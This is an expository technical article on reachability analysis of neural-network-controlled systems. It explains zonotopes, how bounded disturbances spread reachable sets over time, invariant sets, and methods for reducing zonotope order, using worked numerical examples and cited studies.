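# How reachable sets of neural feedback loops grow with disturbance bounds and time horizons

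## Reachable sets of a plant controlled by a neural network

In a neural feedback loop, a neural network controls a physical system, called the plant, such as a car, a quadrotor, or a spacecraft approaching another one. At regular intervals, the network receives the plant's state, a list of numbers such as positions, speeds and angles, and outputs a control input such as a force. The plant responds, and the cycle repeats with the new state. The term "neural feedback loop" comes from *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021); many other authors write "neural-network control system".

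Reachability analysis can prove that such a loop stays safe. A simulation follows one trajectory from one starting state, and no finite number of simulations covers every starting state and every disturbance. A reachability tool computes, for each step, a region that contains every state the loop could be in. This region is usually larger than necessary, and it often grows from step to step until it includes too many unreachable states to prove safety. Some of that growth is real, because disturbances push trajectories apart, and the rest is a by-product of the computation.

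### The loop and its true reachable set

In discrete time the loop obeys

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k))) + w(k), with w(k) in W.

Here x(k) is the state at step k, π is the network, f is the model of the plant and w(k) is the disturbance. The only assumption about the disturbance set W is that it is bounded. No probabilities are assigned to w(k), which may take any value in W at every step, including the worst value every time. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation without the disturbance. Everett and colleagues include the disturbance and also let bounded noise corrupt the measurement that the network receives.

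The true reachable set R(k) is the set of states the loop can be in at step k. R(0) is the initial set X₀, and R(k+1) is the set of all values f(x, π(x)) + w with x in R(k) and w in W.

Computing R(k) exactly is rarely feasible. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide in general whether a loop ever enters a given target region. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves this for ReLU networks, whose neurons output max(z, 0). The proof builds a network that executes one instruction of a two-counter machine, a very simple model of a computer, on each pass around the loop. The plant only returns the network's output as the next state, and the loop starts from a single known state, so the result doesn't depend on complicated physics or a large initial set.

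Over a fixed number of steps, the main difficulty is the amount of computation. A ReLU network turns a set of inputs into a union of convex pieces. In *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) point out that the number of pieces can reach 2 to the power of the number of neurons, so fifty neurons can produce up to about 10¹⁵ pieces. For general nonlinear plants, no exact method exists.

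### Why a set that is too large can still prove safety

Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set R̂(k) guaranteed to contain R(k). *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves this guarantee by induction for loops without a disturbance. The two sets are equal at the start. Suppose R̂(k) contains R(k). Then every successor of a state in R(k) is also a successor of a state in R̂(k), so a set that contains all successors of R̂(k) also contains R(k+1). The same argument holds when w ranges over W at each step.

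If R̂(k) stays outside the unsafe region at every step, then so does R(k), and the loop is safe. When the system must also reach a goal, Everett and colleagues require the last set to lie entirely inside the goal and no earlier set to touch a region the system must avoid.

If R̂(k) extends outside the safe region, the loop may still be safe, because the part outside may contain no reachable states. Xie and Alanwar's method returns either PROVEN or UNKNOWN. An UNKNOWN result doesn't show whether the loop is safe, because it occurs both for unsafe loops and for safe loops with loose enclosures.

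A loop can be proved unsafe with either an inner approximation, which is a set contained in the true reachable set, or a single trajectory that violates the safety requirement. If all of R(k) must stay in the safe region, an inner approximation that leaves the region proves the loop unsafe. Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues (2022), in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets*, extract inner approximations from outer ones for linear systems. CORA, a reachability toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, looks for an unsafe trajectory by simulating random runs, then confirms any violation with a set computation, because ordinary simulation is not rigorous. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe this procedure in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, which presents results from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition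 between verification tools where each problem is classed as verified, falsified or unknown. On a spacecraft-docking problem, CORA's simulated runs look stable but its computed set explodes, and the result is listed as "unknown".

### Zonotopes and Minkowski sums

A tool needs a finite description of each set. A common choice is the zonotope, which is a centre plus all combinations of given vectors, called generators, with coefficients between −1 and 1.

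For a state made of a position and a velocity, a zonotope could have centre (4, 0) and generators (2, 0) and (1, −1). Its points are (4 + 2a + b, −b), where a and b each run from −1 to 1, and they fill a parallelogram with corners (7, −1), (5, 1), (3, −1) and (1, 1). Position runs from 1 to 7 and velocity from −1 to 1, but the two are not independent, and the state furthest ahead, (7, −1), is moving backwards. The parallelogram has area 8, while the rectangle containing every combination of those positions and velocities has area 12.

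The Minkowski sum of two sets is the set of all sums of one point from each. It is used to add the disturbance, and it is easy to compute for zonotopes because the centres add and the two lists of generators are joined. Suppose a disturbance changes the velocity by at most 0.5 in either direction. Then W is a zonotope with centre (0, 0) and the single generator (0, 0.5). Adding W to the parallelogram keeps the centre at (4, 0) and gives three generators, (2, 0), (1, −1) and (0, 0.5). Position still runs from 1 to 7, and velocity now runs from −1.5 to 1.5.

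Linear maps are just as easy, since the tool multiplies the centre and each generator by the matrix. Sums and linear maps are both exact, but each sum lengthens the list of generators. Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, measure this length by the order of the zonotope, which is the number of generators divided by the number of state dimensions. In the example, one sum raises the order from 1 to 1.5. To limit the computation, tools apply order reduction, which replaces a zonotope with a larger one that has fewer generators.

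### One step of a typical tool

Now give the parallelogram a plant and a controller. The position p advances by the velocity v, and the velocity changes by the control input u and the disturbance w:

p' = p + v, v' = v + u + w, with w between −0.5 and 0.5.

The controller is a one-neuron network, u = −max(v, 0), that brakes only when the velocity v is positive.

1. **Bound the network over the current set.** The velocity lies between −1 and 1, and on that range the tool encloses max(v, 0) in a straight band. For an input range from l to r that straddles zero, Kochdumper and colleagues give a linear approximation with slope r/(r − l) and an error of at most −lr/(2(r − l)) either way. Here that means 0.5v + 0.25, give or take 0.25. Such a pair of simple bounds is a relaxation of the network.
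2. **Propagate the plant.** With the middle of the band in place of the neuron, v' is 0.5v − 0.25 before disturbance and error. The centre moves to (4, −0.25), and the generators become (2, 0) and (0, −0.5).
3. **Add W.** This contributes the generator (0, 0.5).
4. **Add the remainder**, the set that covers the approximation error. The band from the first step contributes (0, 0.25). A nonlinear plant would add a remainder of its own: the tool approximates f by a linear or polynomial function and encloses the error over the whole set.
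5. **Reduce the set.** There are now four generators, so the order is 2. Three of them point along the velocity axis and merge into (0, 1.25) without loss. That is luck; in general, reduction makes the set bigger.
6. **Repeat**, with the new set as the input.

The computed set has positions from 2 to 6 and velocities from −1.5 to 1. The position range is exact, but the velocity range is too wide. The true next velocity is min(v, 0) + w, which runs from −1.5 to 0.5, so the computed velocities above 0.5 are unreachable. If the safety rule were that the velocity must not rise above 0.8, this step would be safe, but the tool could not prove it and would return "unknown". With an upper limit of 0.4, the step would be unsafe, and the tool would also return "unknown".

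Most tools for neural feedback loops follow this general scheme, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues call set propagation in *POLAR-Express* (2023). The tools differ in how they represent the reachable set at each step. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved edges. The POLAR-Express tool uses Taylor models, which combine a polynomial in the initial state and time with an error interval. The choice of representation matters a good deal. Early tools for closed loops frequently had large over-approximation errors, according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026).

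### From seconds to control steps

A digital controller usually works by sample-and-hold. Once per control period, the network takes the current state and computes an input, which stays constant until the next sample while the plant's state keeps changing. Kochdumper and colleagues treat the input as an extra state that doesn't change during the period. They combine the set of states with the set of possible inputs, compute where the plant can take this combined set in one period, and then drop the input. Their continuous-time model lets the disturbance vary within a period.

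The number of control steps is the horizon divided by the control period. In the 2026 ARCH-COMP problems:

| Problem | Horizon | Control period | Control steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 s | 0.1 s | 50 |
| Unicycle (a simple car model) | 10 s | 0.2 s | 50 |
| TORA (a cart on a spring), ReLU controller | 20 s | 1 s | 20 |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | 1 s | 40 |

So a tool has to bound the network more times over the shortest horizon, measured in seconds, than over the longest. This count leaves out the work within each period, where a tool may cut the plant's motion into many smaller pieces, each with its own remainder. The count also doesn't apply to immrax, one of the four 2026 entrants, which supports only continuous feedback and so analysed the problems without the sample-and-hold.

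### Four sources of width

The width of a computed set in some coordinate is the distance between its largest and smallest value there. It has four sources:

1. real spread of the initial set;
2. real spread from disturbances;
3. error in bounding the network and the plant;
4. error from storing and simplifying the set.

The first two sources would remain with a perfect tool. The third includes dependency loss, which arises when a tool treats two quantities that depend on the same state as if they varied independently. For example, *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (2022) notes that, for a linear plant, computing the plant's term and the controller's term separately and taking their Minkowski sum gives a set larger than the true one. The fourth source includes the wrapping effect, which is growth caused by enclosing the set in a fixed kind of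 shape after every step.

The worked step shows three of the four. The velocity's computed width of 2.5 consists of 1 from the initial set, 1 from the disturbance and 0.5 from the relaxation of the neuron. The fourth would appear if the tool had stored the starting parallelogram as the rectangle around it. The next position, p + v, would then run from 0 to 8 instead of from 2 to 6, so half of its width would be storage error. This happens because the rectangle loses the information that the states furthest ahead are moving backwards.

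*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) addresses the reverse problem of finding the states that lead to a given target. It similarly attributes the excess to relaxing the network, approximating nonlinear plants and using box-shaped sets, and adds that the box error compounds when the tool forms a box at every step.

These entries classify the width by what it consists of, which is not always what caused it. For linear systems the first two can be separated, so Wetzlinger and colleagues compute the spread of the initial set and the spread from uncertain inputs independently and then add them. With a neural network, these two contributions interact with each other and with the errors. In the next step of the example, the neuron's input runs from −1.5 to 1, and the formula gives an error of 0.3 in either direction. Using the true velocities, −1.5 to 0.5, would have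 given an error of about 0.19. With no disturbance, the true velocities would have run from −1 to 0, where the neuron outputs exactly zero and needs no error term. The whole 0.3 counts as network error because no reachable state corresponds to it. Yet most of it exists only because the disturbance pushed some velocities above zero, and the rest because the previous step's error pushed the bound higher still.

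For curved functions, the approximation error can grow faster than the width of the set. Approximating x² by its tangent at the centre of an interval of half-width h leaves an error of up to h², so a set twice as wide has four times the error. This feedback between set width and error can build quickly. In an example from *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022), the remainder for the network grows from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth.

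A more accurate approximation of a neuron function does not necessarily reduce the total error. Wang and colleagues compare two polynomial enclosures of the sigmoid, an S-shaped neuron function. On its own, the first has a remainder a little over half as wide as the second's. But when the input already carries an error of ±0.1, the first yields a remainder of about ±0.047 and the second only ±0.025, because the first polynomial shrinks the incoming error less.

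For these reasons, finding how much of the growth is real requires a separate estimate of the true set's width, rather than the difference between two tools' widths. The disturbance's contribution is easiest to isolate when the loop starts from a single known state, because all of the true set's width then comes from W.

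## How far a disturbance really spreads the states

For a linear loop, the true reachable set has an exact formula in which the disturbance's contribution is a separate term. The loop is linear if the plant is linear, with matrices A and B, and the controller computes u = Kx. The next state is then Mx + w, where M = A + BK and w is the disturbance. A ReLU network controlling a linear plant gives the same equation plus a constant, as long as no neuron switches between on and off within the set. The constant moves the set but doesn't change its size.

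Applying the equation repeatedly gives

x(1) = Mx(0) + w(0)

x(2) = M²x(0) + Mw(0) + w(1)

x(3) = M³x(0) + M²w(0) + Mw(1) + w(2)

and so on. Each disturbance may take any value in W, whatever the others are, so the set of all possible results is a Minkowski sum. With ⊕ for that sum,

R(k) = MᵏX₀ ⊕ W ⊕ MW ⊕ M²W ⊕ … ⊕ Mᵏ⁻¹W.

This is exact as long as the tool keeps the whole sum and doesn't replace it with a box after each step. Everything after the first term is the disturbance part, D(k).

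Widths add under Minkowski sums, so the width of D(k) in any direction is the sum of the widths of W, MW, and so on in that direction. Kouramas, Raković and colleagues use this property in *On the Minimal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* to find how far D(k) extends without constructing the set.

### Growth with the bound and growth with the horizon

If the disturbance bound doubles, every term MⁱW doubles in width, and so does D(k). Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, write the disturbance set as a fixed shape multiplied by a scale α. At any fixed horizon, the widths of D(k) are proportional to α, and for a two-dimensional state its area is proportional to α². The width of the full set R(k) grows less than proportionally because the initial set's contribution does not depend on α.

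Growth with the horizon depends on M. Take a state that is a single number, with disturbances of at most 0.01 in either direction. For M other than 1, the disturbances can push the state by up to 0.01(Mᵏ − 1)/(M − 1) from where it would otherwise be:

| M | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.0995 | 0.1000 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

Going from 50 to 100 steps increases the spread by half a percent in the first loop, doubles it in the second and multiplies it by 118 in the third. At M = 0.9, old disturbances fade, and the last ten account for about two thirds of the spread at step 50. At M = 1.1, the first ten account for 62% of that spread because each has had at least forty steps to grow. Uncertainty in the starting state also grows at M = 1.1, from ±0.1 to ±11.7 after 50 steps, so the true reachable set can become very large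 even without disturbances.

With more than one state variable, growth can also be polynomial. With the controller switched off, the plant in the worked step is a double integrator: p' = p + v and v' = v + w. A push of size w changes the velocity permanently, and i steps later it has moved the position by iw. Adding up k such pushes gives a velocity spread of k times the bound and a position spread of k(k − 1)/2 times the bound. With a bound of 0.01, the velocity spread after 50 steps is 0.5 and the position spread is 12.25. That position spread is larger than the spread of the unstable loop with M = 1.1, although none of the double integrator's eigenvalues exceeds 1. By step 100 the position spread is 49.5, far smaller than the unstable loop's. Trodden and colleagues use a version in which the disturbance enters through the actuator, which makes the position spread exactly k²/2 times the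 bound.

With the one-neuron brake, u = −max(v, 0), switched back on, the spread is lopsided because the brake cancels any positive velocity within one step but does not act on negative velocity. Starting at rest at position zero, with the same disturbance bound of 0.01, the system can reach velocities from −0.5 to 0.01 and positions from −12.25 to 0.49 after 50 steps. The position spread grows with the square of the number of steps in the negative direction, but only in proportion to the number of steps in the positive direction.

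### Worst-case and likely disturbances

The state reaches the edge of D(k) only if the disturbance takes its worst value at every step. For M = 1 and k = 50, that means 50 full-size disturbances in the same direction. If the disturbances were independent and uniformly distributed between −0.01 and 0.01, the state at step 50 would have a standard deviation of 0.041, and the edge at 0.5 would be about twelve standard deviations out. The real width of the set still includes that edge, even if nobody would ever observe a state there.

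*Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (Modares, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the worst-case requirement enlarges the reachable set. The disturbance has a bounded part and a Gaussian part. Gaussian noise has no largest value, so a worst-case method has to cut it off at a very improbable level, here one in a billion. After four steps, the reachable set at 99.9% confidence was two to three times smaller in area than the set under that cut-off, and the gap widened as the Gaussian share of the disturbance increased. The experiment used a linear plant with two states and an input that could take any value between 2.75 and 3.25, with no neural network or feedback.

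The same experiment shows that a disturbance may contribute little over a short horizon. With the true plant matrices, the area at step four was 15.6. Without the disturbance, the sum formula gives about 14.1 for the same matrices, initial set and inputs, so the disturbance accounts for roughly a tenth of the area. Inferring the matrices from noisy data raised the area to 255.5, and the best refinement of the model and the disturbance set reduced it to 115.2. Modares and colleagues attribute most of that reduction to the refined model.

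### The limit for stable loops

If all eigenvalues of M are smaller than 1 in magnitude, the terms MⁱW shrink towards a point and D(k) approaches a limit, the minimal robust positively invariant set. A set is robust positively invariant if Mx + w is in the set for every x in the set and every w in W, so the loop can never leave it. The minimal one lies inside every other closed set with this property. For M = 0.9 and a disturbance bound of 0.01, it is the interval from −0.1 to 0.1.

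Kouramas and colleagues prove that each D(k) contains the one before it, provided W has zero in its interior, and that the additions shrink geometrically. So for a loop that starts from a known state, the true set never gets narrower, but it soon stops growing noticeably. In *Outer Approximations of The Minimal Disturbance Invariant Set*, Ong and Gilbert treat the sets D(k) as inner approximations of the limit.

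A proof needs an approximation from outside, since the limit is an infinite sum that rarely has a simple description. Raković, Kerrigan and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant approximations of the minimal robust positively invariant set*, worked on this problem for a fixed matrix, and Kouramas and colleagues extended the approach to matrices that change from step to step. For a fixed matrix it works as follows:

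1. Find a number of steps s after which MˢW fits inside αW, for some α below 1.
2. Compute D(s), the sum of the first s terms.
3. Divide by 1 − α. The next s terms add at most α times D(s), the s after that at most α² times, and the whole series adds up to at most D(s)/(1 − α).

For M = 0.9 and s = 10, α is 0.349 and D(s) is 0.0651, so the result is 0.0651/(1 − 0.349) = 0.1. In one dimension, this equals the true limit. In higher dimensions, the result is usually somewhat too large, but increasing s brings it as close to the true limit as the user wants.

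The limit provides a check on computed sets. If a tool's sets for a stable linear loop keep widening long after D(k) has settled, the tool is overestimating the reachable states. The limit also determines whether a constraint can be satisfied at all times. Wang and Axehill (2026), in *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, derive from it a necessary and sufficient condition for at least one starting state to do so. With M = 0.9, the state can be guaranteed to stay within ±0.5 only if the disturbance bound is at most 0.05.

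A stable loop can still amplify a disturbance before it dies out. Put the feedback u = −0.04p − 0.4v on the double integrator, which makes both eigenvalues 0.8. With q = v + 0.2p, the loop becomes

p' = 0.8p + q, q' = 0.8q + w.

With a disturbance bound of 0.01, q stays within 0.05. The position accumulates q, and its limit is 0.25, five times the limit of a one-dimensional loop with the same eigenvalue. A single disturbance of 0.01 moves the position by about 0.02 four and five steps later, and then the effect fades.

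Uncertainty in the initial state can also grow at first. If the starting position is known exactly and the starting velocity only to within ±0.1, the uncertainty in position rises from zero to about ±0.2 by step four, then falls below ±0.03 by step twenty. Widening over the first few steps therefore does not by itself mean that the loop is unstable or the enclosure is loose.

### Nonlinear loops

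Nonlinear loops have no sum formula, but a similar argument gives an upper bound. Suppose that, without disturbances, two states a distance d apart are never more than Ld apart one step later. L is then a Lipschitz constant of the loop. With a disturbance of size at most w̄, the distance between the disturbed state and the undisturbed one grows from s to at most Ls + w̄. Starting from a known state, it is at most

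w̄(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1)

after k steps, which is the scalar formula with L in place of M. In continuous time, Grönwall's inequality gives the corresponding bound w̄(e^(LT) − 1)/L for a horizon T. Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets*, use Grönwall's inequality to show that trajectories under bounded disturbances stay within a bounded region.

The bound works well for that purpose, but it can vastly overestimate the width, depending on how one obtains L. For example, the plant x' = 1.1x + u + w with the controller u = −0.2x has M = 0.9 and a spread of 0.0995 after 50 steps. Bounding the plant and the controller separately gives L = 1.1 + 0.2 = 1.3, because taking absolute values removes the minus sign that makes the controller counteract the motion. With this crudest form of dependency loss, the bound after 50 steps is about 16,600.

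Even the exact L for the combined loop can give a bound that is far too large. For the double integrator with feedback, L is 1.47 in ordinary distance because one step can stretch some differences between states by that factor. No difference stretches that much at every step, but the bound applies the factor every time, so after 50 steps it exceeds five million, while the true position limit is 0.25. L is also a worst case over all states. The brake turns velocity v into min(v, 0), which has slope 1 for negative velocities and 0 for positive ones. L is therefore 1, and the velocity bound after 50 steps is 0.5, while the true maximum is 0.01.

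Measuring distance differently can fix much of this. If the distance between states, under some measure, shrinks by a factor ρ below 1 at every step, the loop is contracting, and the spread in that measure never exceeds w̄/(1 − ρ), however long the horizon. For the double integrator with feedback, take the larger of |p| and 10|q| as the size of a difference. By the two equations above, this size shrinks to at most 0.9 of its value at each step, and a push of 0.01 has size 0.1. The spread therefore stays below 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. This bound is four times the true position limit, but it holds for all time. Lew and colleagues note that contraction also makes accurate over-approximations simpler to compute.

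The idea carries over to ReLU networks on linear plants. Each linear piece of the network gives the loop its own matrix Mᵢ. When two trajectories lie in different pieces, the difference between them evolves according to a weighted average of the matrices, and the weights can change at every step. Kouramas and colleagues analyse exactly this kind of changing matrix. They assume that a positive definite matrix P and a number ψ between 0 and 1 exist such that

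MᵢᵀPMᵢ − P ≤ −ψP for every i.

This condition means that every matrix multiplies the size √(xᵀPx) by at most √(1 − ψ), so the disturbance part again converges to a bounded limit. In their example, one coefficient of the plant may take any value from 0.8 to 1.2 at each step, and disturbances reach 0.1 in each state. With their feedback, the limit extends to about 0.17 in the first state and 0.30 in the second. The condition is difficult to apply to a neural network because one P must satisfy it for every piece, and there may be a great many.

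A contraction bound also requires the loop to contract everywhere the disturbed state can go. Networks and actuators often lose their effect far from the target, so a loop may contract for small disturbances but not for larger ones.

### When the actuator is too weak

If the actuator in the earlier plant x' = 1.1x + u + w can supply at most 1 in either direction, then without disturbances it can hold the state anywhere up to 10, where the plant's own growth of 0.1x per step equals the largest input. Countering a disturbance of up to w̄ uses part of that input, which lowers the limit to 10(1 − w̄). The controller also has to choose u before it knows w, so even from zero the state may be at w̄ one step later. The loop can therefore stay bounded only if w̄ ≤ 10(1 − w̄), so w̄ can be at most 1/1.1, or about 0.909.

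With a disturbance bound of 0.90, the controller u = −1.1x keeps the state within 0.90 forever. At 0.92, no controller can keep the state bounded. The worst disturbance always pushes the state in the direction it is already heading, making it diverge exponentially.

Trodden and colleagues prove a general version for linear plants, measuring inputs and disturbances along the direction associated with an eigenvalue λ. If λ is real and greater than 1, and the allowed set of states isn't very small compared with the input range, the critical disturbance is at most the input range divided by λ. Above the critical disturbance, no state-feedback controller, including any neural network, can keep the state in the set for all disturbances. Making the set larger doesn't raise this limit, but it does help for a stable plant, because the formula for 0 < λ < 1 adds (1 − λ) times the size of the set.

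The direction that grows fastest is not always the one that fails at the smallest disturbance. In one example, the eigenvalues are 1.2 and −1.5, the input lies between −0.5 and 1, and the same disturbance bound applies to both coordinates. The formulas give a critical bound of about 0.53 for the faster direction and only 0.29 for the slower one, along which the input has much less effect. These thresholds are sufficient for failure but not necessary, so the true critical value can be lower. For a double integrator whose disturbance enters through the actuator, the eigenvector formula puts the threshold at the actuator's full range, but an exhaustive search finds a slightly lower value.

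These results describe the best possible controller, and a particular network may fail under much smaller disturbances. The one-neuron brake applies no force at negative velocities, so the effect of any disturbance, however small, can build up without limit. Even exactly computed reachable sets would keep growing unless the controller were changed or W excluded pushes in the negative direction.

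## Adding generators and reducing their number

For a linear loop, R(k) is a Minkowski sum with one disturbance term per step. A zonotope-based tool can store the whole sum, so the stored set is exactly as wide as the true one. But each step adds generators, and most tools eventually reduce their number, which is the only operation that adds false width in a linear loop.

### Why joining the lists is exact

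Write the generators of a zonotope as the columns of a matrix G. A point of the first set is c₁ + G₁a, where every entry of a lies between −1 and 1, and a point of the second is c₂ + G₂b. Adding the two points gives

(c₁ + c₂) + G₁a + G₂b,

which belongs to the zonotope with centre c₁ + c₂ and both lists of generators. Conversely, the coefficients of any point in that zonotope split into an a and a b, so the point is the sum of one point from each set. The joined zonotope contains every possible sum and nothing else. Scott, Raimondo and colleagues (2016), in *Constrained zonotopes*, prove the result this way for a more general class of sets.

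Widths add for the same reason. In the direction of a unit vector d, a zonotope extends Σ|d·gᵢ| to either side of its centre, with one term per generator. New generators add terms to this sum without changing the existing ones.

The proof assumes that a and b can take any combination of values. A new disturbance satisfies this because it doesn't depend on the state. The plant's term and the controller's term both depend on the state, so their Minkowski sum is too large.

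A tool that stored corners instead of generators would become impractical much sooner. In d dimensions, the set after about n steps may have more than (2n)^(d−1)/√d corners (Le Guernic, Girard and Maler, 2006, *Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Inputs*). For four states and 50 steps, that is half a million corners, while a zonotope that gains a few generators per step needs only a few hundred in total.

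### How long the list gets

Neural networks lengthen the list much faster than disturbances do. Take a loop with four states and a controller with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons, and let the initial set be a box with four generators. Each step adds:

- 2 generators for the disturbance;
- 4 for the plant's remainder;
- up to 128 for the network, one for each neuron whose input range straddles zero and therefore needs an error band.

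After 50 steps the zonotope has up to 4 + 50 × 134 = 6,704 generators, which is order 1,676.

This is an upper bound, since neurons that stay on or off across the whole set add no generators. If the network outputs a single control input, all of its error generators push the state in the same direction, and the tool can merge them into one without loss. The total is then 354, or order 88.5. With two or more control inputs, the error generators generally point in different directions and can't be merged this way.

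The disturbance adds 100 of the 6,704 generators, and the network adds up to 6,400. Keeping every disturbance generator exactly would therefore take little extra computation. However, a tool that reduces the whole list may still enclose the disturbance generators more loosely, because it reduces them together with the generators for the network's errors.

Memory is hardly a problem here, because 6,704 generators with four entries each take up about 0.2 megabytes. Multiplying them all by a matrix is quick, but operations that combine generators with each other require much more computation. A plant with quadratic terms produces products of pairs of coefficients, and 6,704 coefficients form about 22 million pairs. The formula for the exact volume has one determinant for every choice of four generators, or about 84 trillion determinants.

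### Boxes, rotated boxes and absorption

To reduce the order, a tool keeps some generators and encloses the others, the surplus, in something simpler.

The simplest enclosure is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. Along axis j, the box extends

rⱼ = Σ|gᵢⱼ|

to either side, where the sum runs over the surplus generators. In n dimensions, n generators parallel to the axes, with lengths r₁ to rₙ, replace the whole surplus. Reaching order ρ therefore means keeping (ρ − 1)n generators and boxing the rest.

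In *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes*, Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff (2017) credit the usual rule for choosing which generators to replace with a box to Antoine Girard's 2005 work on uncertain linear systems, and the box itself to earlier work by Kühn. Girard's rule picks the generators with the smallest ‖g‖₁ − ‖g‖∞, the sum of a generator's absolute entries minus the largest one. This value is zero for a generator parallel to an axis, which fits into the box without loss. A variant by Combastel picks the shortest generators instead.

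Kopetzki and colleagues also propose a rotated box. The tool aligns the box with the principal axes of the surplus, which are the eigenvectors of GGᵀ. For a long, thin, slanted set, such a box can be much tighter than an upright one.

Absorption, which Krsmanović and colleagues attribute to the paper by Scott and colleagues, adds no new generators at all. The tool picks n generators that span the space and puts them in a matrix G*. It writes each surplus generator as a combination of them, g = G*v with v = (G*)⁻¹g, and then lengthens the j-th basis generator by the factor

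1 + Σ|vⱼ|,

summing over the surplus. This amounts to drawing the box in a slanted coordinate system whose axes are the basis generators.

### Reducing one zonotope by hand

The zonotope from the earlier Minkowski-sum example has the generators (2, 0), (1, −1) and (0, 0.5), so its order is 1.5. Reducing it to order 1 leaves two generators.

Box reduction adds the generators' absolute entries, giving 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 for position and 0 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for velocity. The new generators are (3, 0) and (0, 1.5).

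**Rotated box.** The matrix GGᵀ has rows (5, −1) and (−1, 1.25), and its eigenvectors point along (4, −1) and (1, 4). Enclosing the set in a box aligned with these eigenvectors gives generators of about (3.18, −0.79) and (0.41, 1.65).

With (2, 0) and (1, −1) as the basis for absorption, the surplus generator (0, 0.5) equals 0.25 times the first basis generator minus 0.5 times the second. Scaling the basis generators by 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 gives the new generators (2.5, 0) and (1.5, −1.5).

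With the controller switched off and no new disturbance, the next position is p + v and the velocity stays the same. The last column of the table gives the width of that next position:

| Set | Area | Position width | Velocity width | Next position width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Box | 18 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Rotated box | 22.2 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| Absorption | 15 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

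The box preserves the current position and velocity ranges, but it makes the next position range almost twice as wide as it should be. Although absorption widens the current position range from 6 to 8, it gives the exact position range at the next step. A user who compared only the current ranges would therefore pick the box, which is the worse method for the next step.

The result of absorption depends heavily on the basis. The basis (2, 0) and (0, 0.5) gives the same result as the box, with area 18, while the basis (1, −1) and (0, 0.5) gives an area of 30.

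### Tightness after a single reduction

Kopetzki and colleagues compared the methods on random zonotopes, 100 for each combination of dimension and order, and reduced each one to order 1. Their score is the n-th root of the volume ratio, roughly the growth per dimension. These are the average scores for six-dimensional zonotopes of order 6:

| Method | Score | Approximate volume ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
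| Box | 1.67 | 21 | under 0.5 ms |
| Rotated box | 1.59 | 16 | 1 ms |
| Search over all bases | 1.45 | 9 | 556 s |
| Direct optimisation of the volume | 1.39 | 7 | 3.4 s |

The volume ratios here are the average scores raised to the sixth power, so a box with a modest-looking score of 1.67 has about 21 times the volume of the set it replaces. From 20 dimensions up, only the box and the rotated box were fast enough to use, and the rotated box was slightly tighter.

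Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019), in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*, also treat reduction as an optimisation problem. They minimise an upper bound on the Hausdorff distance, which here is how far the reduced set extends beyond the original. Any sufficiently large zonotope is a valid starting point, but a good one can be hard to find.

The choice of reduction method does not always matter much. *Robust explicit model predictive control for hybrid linear systems with parameter uncertainties* (2023) compares seven methods on zonotopes from a model of a pendulum that can hit a wall. Their volume errors were very similar, and the paper concludes that the geometry of the sets matters more than the method. The comparison measures volume immediately after a reduction, so it can miss the effect on the next step, as the hand example shows.

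### Choosing a reduction for the next step

Krsmanović and colleagues designed RAZeR to take the next step into account. Before reducing the set, the tool estimates the matrix M that will carry it forward. It then calculates what boxing or absorbing each surplus generator would cost after that map:

boxing cost = ‖ |M||g| ‖₁ − ‖Mg‖₁

absorption cost = ‖ |MG*||v| ‖₁ − ‖Mg‖₁

The bars around a matrix or vector denote the absolute value of each entry. In both formulas, the first term is the total half-width that the generator contributes after being enclosed and mapped, and the second is what it would have contributed if left alone.

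In the hand example, M has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Boxing replaces (1, −1) with (1, 0) and (0, 1), which contribute a total half-width of 3 after the map. Without boxing, the map would send (1, −1) to (0, −1), which contributes only 1. Boxing therefore adds 2 to the total half-width, or 4 to the total width, which accounts for the whole difference between the widths 9 and 5 in the table. Absorbing (0, 0.5) adds no width after the map.

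RAZeR absorbs the generators for which absorption widens the set less than Girard's boxing would, and boxes the rest. If the estimate of M is wrong, the resulting set may be wider, but proofs that use it remain valid because it still contains the original zonotope.

The experiments covered eleven scenarios at orders 3, 5, 10 and 20, which makes 44 runs per method. RAZeR completed all of them. In the others, the set sometimes exploded: once with Girard's method, five times with Combastel's, 26 times with the rotated box and 35 times with absorption alone. These are some of the final widths:

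| Scenario | Order | Girard | Rotated box | Absorption | RAZeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LALO-W05 (enzyme activity) | 3 | 1.69 | exploded | exploded | 1.35 |
| LALO-W05 (enzyme activity) | 20 | 0.0605 | exploded | exploded | 0.0418 |
| GENE (genetic model) | 3 | 0.111 | exploded | exploded | 0.111 |
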